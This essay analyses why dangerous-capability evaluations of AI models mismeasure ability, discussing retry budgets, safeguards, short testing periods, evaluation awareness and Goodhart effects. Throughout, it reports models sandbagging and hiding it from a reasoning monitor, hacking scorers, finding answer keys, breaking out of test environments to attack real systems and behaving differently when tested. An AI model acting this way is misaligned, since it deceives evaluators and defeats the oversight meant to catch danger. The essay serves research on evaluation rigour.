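Most benchmarks accept one answer per run, although a real user can try again. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers and counted a run as successful if any of them was right. The average score rose by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam between the first answer and the best result. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it didn't.

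That feedback is more realistic for some dangers than for others. Someone attacking a server usually finds out at once whether the attack worked, but someone trying to grow a virus may wait days for a result and still not know which step failed. Allowing unlimited answers with instant marking is therefore a fair test of hacking, but it could overstate the help a novice would get with biology. Even without marking, the scoring assumes someone can pick the correct answer out of everything the model submitted.

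An evaluator with a fixed budget can use it for one long run or several short ones, and this choice can change the measured success rate. Splitting the budget into ten runs raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

Choosing between many short runs and one long run could change the result of a cyber test. Ten short runs might all end before the model has crossed the simulated network, while one long run could miss the ability of a model that succeeds one time in ten. An evaluator who wants to rule out the ability needs several runs that are each long enough to finish the task, which takes more compute than either option.

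### Why evaluators ask for versions without safeguards

When a model refuses a question because of its safety training, evaluators can only guess whether it could have answered correctly, and they disagree about how to score the refusal. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's knowledge of biology, leaves them out. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, SecureBio's method would lower Astra's score from 90% to 86%.

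Adjustments are even less useful for long tasks. If a model refuses the third step of a simulated attack, it never attempts the other 29, and nobody can calculate how it would have done. Evaluators therefore ask developers to provide a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow requests that the public version would refuse, and to switch off the separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI did this when it tested whether Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the safeguards had been on, a low score could have meant only that they had blocked the model.

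Because safeguards can fail, evaluators need separate evidence about the model and about its safeguards. An institute that can test only the public version often can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or its safeguards are blocking it.

Removing refusals doesn't always reveal much. OpenAI ran a helpful-only version of Astra on three of its four current tests for the Critical threshold in biology.

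| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a bacterial virus (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Refusals evidently explain little of the gap between Astra's scores and these thresholds, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was below them. They also don't explain Astra's 0% on the test that OpenAI is retiring, since the helpful-only version scored 0% too. The helpful-only version did slightly worse on the protein test, perhaps by chance or because its different training affected other abilities. This is a reason to test both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did for that test.

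### Short testing periods

Outside evaluators often have only days with a model before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. AISI didn't have time to finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks. These tests mainly measured the model's inclinations and how well people could supervise it, but tests of dangerous capabilities face the same deadlines. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a time horizon, so it couldn't complete a standard evaluation in three days.

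The effect of rushed testing is harder to measure than the effect of a small token budget, because someone would have to give comparable teams different amounts of time with the same model and compare their best results. But rushing clearly lowers scores, since an evaluator with only a few days can fix fewer faults in the scaffold and try fewer prompts. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. A developer might prefer a weak test if a high score would delay the model's release.

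### When models recognise a test

A model could also behave differently in a test because of evaluation awareness, the term researchers use when a model detects that it is being tested. They usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run at OpenAI. This shows that awareness can grow quickly during training, but one run can't show how fast it grows in general. A year later, Apollo found awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting for how long the model reasons. Astra reached 50.6% at the highest setting. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the test scenarios affect how often a model becomes suspicious.

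A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity. Anthropic found signs of recognition on 26% of the problems in a software benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to take part. These signs suggest that the model represents the test as a test, but don't show that it behaves differently as a result.

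Tests of inclination provide direct evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour. A model took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo experimentally suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. Some of its good behaviour in the original test therefore depended on its belief that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because it showed high awareness of being tested and partly because the testing period was short.

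Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI put Astra in a simulated cybersecurity test where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra attacked software suppliers outside the test in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly judged the suppliers to be fake, the result would overstate the danger. AISI doesn't know how much this influenced Astra, and points out that other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

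Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the effect directly with an evaluation differential, the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions that resemble ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the highest acceptable rate is 10%, so it appears to pass. If the differential is minus 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, and the model should have failed.

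They also prove that an average score cannot reveal the differential. One model might behave well in every test and badly everywhere else, while another behaves well half the time in both settings. If an evaluator mixes equal numbers of both kinds of situation and reports only the average, each model scores 50%. More runs of the same mixture would not distinguish the models, but reporting a score for each setting would.

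When a model notices that it is being tested, the effect on a result's validity depends on what the evaluator claims. The claim that the model can break into a particular network remains true even if the model knew the network was a test. The claim that it schemes in 5% of cases becomes doubtful outside the test, and the claim that it is below the threshold may be false if the model suppressed the behaviour because of the test.

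The differential, which compares a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, is harder to apply to dangerous capabilities because many of the tasks have no ordinary counterpart. Few users ask a model to take over a company's network, so evaluators may have no realistic comparison to make. A model that hid an ability in both settings would also have a differential of zero, so the comparison would not reveal the ability.

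### When models hold back

Recognising a test lowers a model's capability score only if the model deliberately underperforms in response, which is called sandbagging. A model that recognises a cyber test but still performs at its full ability gives the evaluator the same information as one that doesn't recognise it.

Researchers demonstrated sandbagging in two ways in 2024. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects. The models did so while keeping most of their performance on general questions. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with a document indicating that high scores would lead to the removal of their mathematical ability. Some of them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then scored lower, although nobody had told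 them to underperform. The scenario was artificial, but it showed that a model could underperform because of information it came across during a test.

In September 2026, OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyber-attacks. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same drop. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitoring program that read their reasoning identified nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately got wrong, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On an internal software-engineering test, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

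OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." That is a serious weakness in a method that treats a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety. But the experiments show what Astra can do when instructed, and they give no reason to think it held back in OpenAI's real capability tests. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and mentioned the monitor but didn't ask it to hide anything, the monitor caught the sandbagging about as often as when OpenAI hadn't mentioned monitoring.

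The evidence for the two threats is therefore unequal. Experiments have shown that awareness changes the results of inclination tests. They have also shown that models can hold back on ability tests, sometimes without being told to, and that monitors can miss it. The Astra experiments do not show the remaining step, in which a model recognises a real dangerous-capability evaluation and chooses to fail it.

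AISI tested possible defences in auditing games published in 2025. One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team couldn't reliably pick them out from a group that also contained normal models. Further training was a better way to recover the hidden abilities, and a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. However, training sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

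That ambiguity matters less for measuring dangerous capabilities than for catching a deceptive model. If a little training raises a score from 40% to 70%, the developer should plan for a model that can reach 70%, whether it was holding back or unfamiliar with the task. The method requires permission to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack. It also requires a correct solution to demonstrate, which evaluators may not have for the hardest attacks.

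## How cheating and faulty scoring distort results

Refusals and small budgets can make a model look weaker than it is, while faults in the test can distort its score in either direction. In the invented hospital test, for example, a model could pass by reading codes left in an open folder. Other faults cause correct work to be scored as a failure. An evaluator therefore can't correct for faulty scoring by assuming that every score is too high.

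### How a program marks the work

A suite like METR's produces too many runs to score by hand, so evaluators write programs to do it. These programs usually check only the result, not how the model reached it. They may compare the submitted text with a stored answer, run tests on code the model wrote, or check whether a server or database is in the required state. When answers vary too much for such checks, another language model can score them.

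Each check is a substitute for what the task's author wanted. In an example from CAISI, the evaluator wants a model to fix a fault in a program, but the scoring program checks only that the code passes a set of tests. The model can therefore pass without fixing the fault, by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected values. A capable agent can run commands, read files and sometimes search the internet, so it has many possible ways to pass, and it needs only one that the author did not foresee.

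Training may make cheating more likely. Developers often train models on tasks with automatic scoring and reinforce whatever earns a high score. CAISI's *Background* notes that models may have had chances to learn how to get around a weak scorer before an evaluator tests them.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a sound test of agents. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring program passes an agent if and only if it has completed the task. A test that breaks either condition can pass agents that lack the ability or fail agents that have it.

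### Broken tasks, weak checkers, exposed answers and unclear rules

Broken tasks can lower an agent's score because no agent can complete them as intended. OSWorld, a benchmark for using a computer through its screen, includes tasks on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section. They estimate that this lowered a leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points, about the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause.

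A weak scoring program marks some work incorrectly. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and some of its airline tasks contain impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct response to these requests leaves the booking database unchanged, so the scoring program passes any agent that makes no changes. An agent that always returns an empty reply therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

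Agents can sometimes find the answer to a task without solving it. CAISI found that agents had discovered a flag from Cybench, the public set of security puzzles, in a configuration file where someone had accidentally left it. Solutions can also be available in a program's version history or on a public website. A related fault lets an agent change the files that determine its score.

Unclear or overly strict instructions can distort scores even when the task and the checker work. CAISI had not told models that they couldn't look up published solutions to Cybench puzzles. Its instructions for CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web software, were too strict because they banned looking up any further information about a flaw. CAISI considered it reasonable for an agent to download the software's source code, as human researchers often do. A model that obeyed the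 ban would lose this legitimate method and might score lower than one that ignored it, so part of any gap between their scores would reflect whether they followed the rule.

These faults matter even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote CAISI's account, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They ask whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

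### How large the errors are

Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. The researchers then measured the effect of several faults, and separately used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Fault | Possible or measured error |
|---|---|---|
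| τ-bench, airline tasks | An empty reply passes impossible requests | 38 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests cover too few kinds of input | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (use of websites) | Loose text matching and an unvalidated AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | An agent can replace the tests | 100% without completing any task |
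| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | A weak checker and a shortcut to the target | 33 points too high before repair |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures are scores an agent could get by doing nothing or replacing the tests, and they are not evidence that any leading model did either. The KernelBench figure reflects an error that had already occurred, found by re-examining AI-written code that the benchmark had accepted. A possible error of 100% still matters because a later model may find the loophole.

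CVE-Bench is the closest of these to a dangerous-capability evaluation. For one type of attack, its scoring program looked for a particular command in the database's log without checking that the command had run, so an agent could earn credit for a failed attack. Zhu and colleagues found a second fault because agents kept passing the test for one kind of attack in trial runs. The agents could reach the target server directly instead of making the web application contact it. A developer who judged cyber ability by the original scores would have badly overestimated it.

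Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They used language models to search 1,634 run records from three of the benchmarks and checked a sample of the results by hand. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the official answer online in eight cases. On two benchmarks of scientific programming, agents sometimes wrote plausible-looking results into their code so that it would pass the tests.

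The records also showed problems that could have lowered scores. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The agent might have failed those tasks anyway, but the obstacles were much more common than the eight retrieved answers, so correcting only for the cheating could leave these scores too low. AssistantBench's instruction not to guess had a similar effect, because Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the information it needed.

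A scaffold that came with τ-bench gave agents worked examples taken from the test itself, a fault that did not depend on the models' choices. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after they had paid for the runs, and they dropped that scaffold's results.

CAISI searched its own past evaluations for cheating in a similar way. It gave several reviewer models the record of each run, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, and people then confirmed each successful case.

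| Benchmark | What the model did | Share of runs that passed this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code to satisfy the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

CAISI treats these rates as lower bounds. They are also averages across models of very different ability. In the Cybench data, only the newer and more capable models, o3 and GPT-5, solved puzzles with answers from the internet, so a rate that includes much older models understates the problem for new ones. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks. The analysis covered 15 tasks, so three tasks with loopholes could raise a model's score by up to 20 percentage points.

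Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none ever guessed correctly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives a more alarming picture partly because AISI counted all attempts, including failed ones. Every model it examined on its cyber tests made some, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reviews run records by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

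It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no consistent relation across the models it tested and suspects that training methods matter more. CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic rewrote benchmark tasks so that nobody could solve them honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The two findings may be compatible, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task, and stronger models are better at finding ways to cheat.

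### Models that retrieve the answers

Contamination happens when test material enters a model's training data. A model with internet access can also find the material while it takes the test, even if the evaluator wrote the questions after the model's training ended.

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research whose questions combine many highly specific clues. The model noticed that the questions looked like those of a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. Finding the key took real skill at web research, so the result is some evidence of the ability BrowseComp was built to measure, but it is poor evidence that the model could answer an equally hard question with no published key.

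Evaluators can block access to benchmark answers to see how much looking them up raised a model's score. CAISI reports that the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers, and that their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. Some of the drop might come from losing legitimate reference material on the same site, so the 15% may overstate the effect of cheating.

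Agents sometimes look for information about the scoring instead of the answers. After investigating the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In the cases above, evaluators could usually remove the cheated runs or repair the test and still report a score. METR could not do so when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

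OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, and let it read the model's raw reasoning. It also supplied updated answers to a METR risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions or tone. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

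METR ran the model on Time Horizon 1.1, its suite of 228 tasks. It defined cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of simple scaffold. It noted that the scaffold's prompts and task wording can also affect the rate.

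METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures. This time it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings. Even if the time horizon doubles every 89 days, models would need more than a year to close that gap. The interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't cover this uncertainty because it is calculated by counting every cheating attempt as a failure.

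Leaving out the disputed runs can also distort the result, because it can remove whole tasks from the evaluation. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks six times each. It cheats on every run of six tasks, honestly passes every run of one, and honestly fails every run of the other three. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Without the cheated runs, the rate is 25%, but it covers only four tasks, and all the successes come from one of them. The evaluator has learned nothing about the six excluded tasks.

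METR had the same difficulty, because removing the cheating attempts left no data for several of its informative long tasks. Failures on long tasks put an upper limit on a strong model's horizon. With too few of them, very long horizons fit the data almost as well as moderate ones, which is why the upper limit could reach 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated can also bias the result, because it amounts to assuming that those runs would otherwise have gone like the remaining ones. If the model cheated mostly when it was stuck, honest attempts would usually have failed, and the 71-hour figure is too high. The bias would be smaller if the model cheated wherever it noticed a loophole, however hard the task was.

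The other two treatments depend on equally doubtful assumptions. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of those tasks honestly, which probably makes the 11.3-hour estimate too low. But METR could mark only the cheating it detected, and any cheating it missed would raise the estimate. Counting cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. It also produces a horizon about nine times as long as the longest tasks in the suite, so no run could test it.

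METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of the model's ability, which also left the model's rank uncertain. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* places the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. Either of the other figures would have put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Opus 4.6, which scored 12 hours.

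METR still judged that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing systems and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, but it made the conclusion depend much less on METR's own measurement and much more on evidence from the developer.

### Earlier signs in METR's tests

A year earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had shown that cheating can affect some tasks far more than others. It focuses on OpenAI's o3, though METR had seen similar behaviour in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR counted cheating in 39 of o3's 128 runs on RE-Bench, its set of AI research problems, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, its broader set of software tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in all 21 runs.

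If all of those runs had earned credit and been counted as passes instead of failures, o3's success rate would have been 30 percentage points higher on RE-Bench and less than one point higher on HCAST. RE-Bench tasks are among the longest in METR's suite, so a modest amount of cheating overall can have a large effect on a model's estimated time horizon.

METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program. Access to the program would make the scorer easier to bypass and might also give the model the idea of cheating. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't establish that this access caused the difference.

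A small course project, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, varied the instructions for one of these tasks. In its setup, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions made no difference, but a further instruction that described the situation reduced the number to three in ten, a drop that would be unlikely by chance. The result covers only one task, and a language model classified the runs as cheating or not. Still, it supports METR's warning that a cheating rate depends on both the model and the wording of the test.

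### Failure, ability or safety finding

Whether a cheated run should count as a failure depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If the claim is that a model can do 20 hours of skilled software work, a run in which it read the answer to a 20-hour task is no evidence for that claim. Counting the run as a failure also prevents the model from gaining an advantage by cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators discard the affected runs when cheating is rare, and design the scoring to fail them automatically when it is common.

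Counting cheated runs as failures can be dangerous when a developer uses a low score to rule an ability out. A model that cheats more often then appears less capable, even if it could have solved the tasks honestly. A developer with a capability threshold at a 40-hour horizon would have placed GPT-5.6 Sol below it on METR's standard figure and above it on the other two. When the aim is to rule out a danger, it is better to treat a cheated run as a missing result. The evaluator can then close the loophole and repeat the run, or assume in the meantime that the model might have passed.

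Sometimes the cheating itself demonstrates a dangerous ability. In one AISI cyber test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. A scoring program would record only a failure, although the run is useful evidence of the model's skill at attacking computers. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents broke into a real company, which is stronger evidence of cyber ability than passing the simulated task would have been.

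Some cheating in cyber tests shows little skill. On CVE-Bench, the task was to crash a server through a specific flaw, but some models instead flooded it with data until it stopped responding. An attacker might be satisfied with either result, but flooding a server is a crude and familiar method, so it doesn't show that the model can exploit the flaw. The evaluator should credit the ability the model used, which may be greater or smaller than the one the task was meant to test.

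Cheating can also be evidence of a model's inclinations. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In separate tests of coding work, OpenAI found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the absolute rates were low. Transformer reports that the model took seriously objectionable actions in about 1 in 400 tasks taken from OpenAI employees' real coding work. That rate covers actions such as inventing research results or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model would cheat on a test.

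Cheating is weaker evidence of a model's inclination to cheat when the rules were unclear. AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some of them may have misunderstood what the task allowed. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and went ahead anyway. Such a run is much better evidence of willingness to break rules than one in which the model never mentioned the rules.

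METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and would probably catch worse behaviour too. It would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer thinks a finding by Apollo Research complicates this view. GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, which could mean that it recognised fewer tests or that it had stopped mentioning them.

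Even careful reviewers can miss cheating in long runs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the record of a single long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and that no search is guaranteed to find everything important in it. A low count of detected cheating is therefore weaker evidence of honest work on a week-long task than on a ten-minute one.

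## What happens when an evaluation becomes a development target

Developers can distort a model's score long before the test begins. They choose the training data, the training methods and the version of the model that they release, and they often know which evaluations outsiders will run. Once a score affects sales, investment or regulation, they have a reason to make those choices with the score in mind. The score then becomes a worse measure of ability, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Training a model to do well on a dangerous-capability test can also make it more dangerous.

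### Four ways a score can separate from ability

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which acting on a metric weakens its link to the goal it stands in for: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In capability testing, the metric is the score, which stands in for the model's ability.

Regressional Goodhart can happen without bad intentions. Every score contains some luck, so anyone who picks the highest score is picking partly for luck. Suppose a training run produces saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and each checkpoint's score equals its ability plus random noise. Ability and noise each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The developer tests ten checkpoints and keeps the highest-scoring one.

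Because the two variances add, scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 units. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring checkpoint scores about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2 units above average. Only half of the variance in scores comes from ability, so on average that checkpoint's ability is about 1.1 units above the mean, half its lead in score.

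| Checkpoints compared | Winner's score above average | Winner's ability above average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The highest-scoring checkpoint is still the best choice, as Garrabrant (2017) notes in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, but reporting 2.2 units as the improvement is a mistake. A developer that knows how noisy the test is can reduce the figure accordingly, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this form of the problem as the easiest to overcome. Garrabrant also suggests using a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's. If the developer retests the winner on new tasks, the luck that helped it win won't carry over, and its expected lead will be 1.1 units.

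On a small test, picking the checkpoint with the best score can be enough to change a decision. In the invented hospital example, the model passed 55% of 40 tasks and the threshold was 60%. If ten checkpoints each had an independent 55% chance of passing every task, the best score would average about 67%, above the threshold, even though all ten are equally capable. The gain from picking the best would be smaller if some tasks were always easy and others always hard, as they often are in practice.

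Large errors can do more damage than a bell curve would suggest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, higher scores can go with worse results at the top of the range. A loophole in a scoring program can produce errors of roughly this kind. Most checkpoints gain nothing from it, but one that finds it might pass every task, as agents could on the freelance-programming benchmark SWE-Lancer by replacing the tests. A developer that kept the highest-scoring checkpoint would then be selecting for skill at finding loopholes.

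Extremal Goodhart occurs when a metric works over its usual range and fails beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Suppose a tenth of a test's tasks each require a detail that the instructions omit. Scores up to 90% can reflect skill, but a model can exceed 90% only by guessing or remembering those details. An evaluator who had tested only weaker models would have seen scores rise with skill and had no warning that this would stop above 90%.

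In causal Goodhart, someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Garrabrant imagines a person who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. On the hospital test, a model that can break into networks will submit the secret codes, but a developer could also get a model to submit them by putting them in its training data. This would raise the score without changing the model's ability to break in.

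Adversarial Goodhart involves another party whose goals differ from the evaluator's. If a government relaxed its rules for models that score below 60% on the hospital test, a developer might weaken its model at those tasks and leave the rest of its hacking skill intact. If customers paid more for high scores, the developer might hire contractors to write practice tasks on the tested topics. A model that sandbags is also an adversary in this sense.

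### How the pressure reaches a score

Contamination is the most direct way that an evaluation's use as a development target can make its scores less valid. OpenAI's definition of contamination covers close variants of a task as well as the exact questions and answers, because a model exposed to a lightly reworded problem has much the same advantage as one exposed to the original.

Estimates of how much of METR's material is exposed depend on which tasks one counts. Witkin objects that about 34% of all tasks in HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, have public solutions and have therefore almost certainly entered training data. In the 228-task suite that METR used for most of 2026, it counts about 15% of tasks as having public problems and solutions: 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, one of the 66 very short tasks and all five AI research tasks. Each public listing includes a request that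 developers not train on it.

Contamination can also distort a trend. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that a model can't have trained on a task written after the model was finished, while every later model might have. Any inflation in scores would therefore tend to grow over time, so contamination is one of the few errors that could steepen METR's trend line rather than just shift it up or down. The contributor adds that METR can't be certain which tasks are private, since a task's author might have reused the idea elsewhere without telling anyone.

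A developer can also train on similar tasks without seeing the test. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR explains that developers can turn almost any automatically scored task into a training exercise, and that they train extensively on such exercises. To avoid overestimating real-world performance at all, a test would need tasks more realistic than the developers' own, which METR considers hard to achieve. A model might therefore have trained on hundreds of similar tasks before it is tested on a private METR task.

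Developers compare training methods, data mixtures and scaffolds as well as checkpoints, and they keep whatever scores well. Each choice selects for ability, but also for fit to the quirks of the tests used. This can continue for years without anyone training on a test question.

Selective reporting also favors lucky results, as when a company runs 20 benchmarks and publishes only its five best scores. Outside evaluators reduce this problem but may need the company's permission to publish, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't tell from one approved report whether the company would also approve an embarrassing one.

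Finally, developers may put their effort into whatever evaluators measure. The scores can then all be accurate and still mislead people who read them as a sign of general progress. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that the suite covers only coding, on which AI companies concentrate disproportionately. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for coding, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. But customers also pay for coding, so companies would probably have focused on it even without METR's evaluation.

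### When a developer gains from a low score

The incentive reverses at a capability threshold, because crossing it can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. The developer in the hospital example could test ten equally able checkpoints and expect the lowest score to be about 43%, well below the threshold. It could also use a clumsy scaffold, set a small token budget, leave refusals in place or stop testing early. It wouldn't have to falsify anything, and outsiders might see only the low score.

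A developer can have reasons to want the same score to be both high and low. A long time horizon attracts customers and investors, but a company whose policy required new safeguards at 40 hours would want its model to score below that. The commercial incentive probably dominates while models are far below a threshold, and the incentive to stay under it grows as they approach. Developers therefore have the most reason to keep scores low near the threshold, where the scores matter most for safety.

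METR tried to check for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It used another AI system to review the model's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. It also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" to address the company's own conduct. METR (2025) reports that the answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The checklist relies on the company's honesty, but it makes dishonesty harder because the company would have to give a false answer instead of staying silent.

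Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers in its biology tests, which raises the scores that could trigger its safeguards. It also declared GPT-6 Astra a Critical model, although this limited what it could offer customers. But METR concluded that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much the company's research was accelerating. A company near a threshold has a motive to understate this, though honest caution about noisy data could lead to the same result. These cases can't establish how common weak testing is, because people seldom have a reason to investigate a low score from a weak test.

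### Safetywashing

A developer can also choose a measure that will improve anyway and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper of that name. They used ordinary benchmarks to calculate a general capability score for each language model in a set, and found that results on many safety benchmarks closely followed that score. On those benchmarks, a developer could report a safety improvement just by training a more capable model.

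More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. For example, Desai and colleagues found that the social-bias test produced rankings similar to those of reasoning tests. Neither result shows that a developer meant to mislead anyone. Some kinds of safety may also improve with ability, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. In that case, a correlation between safety and capability scores is not a defect.

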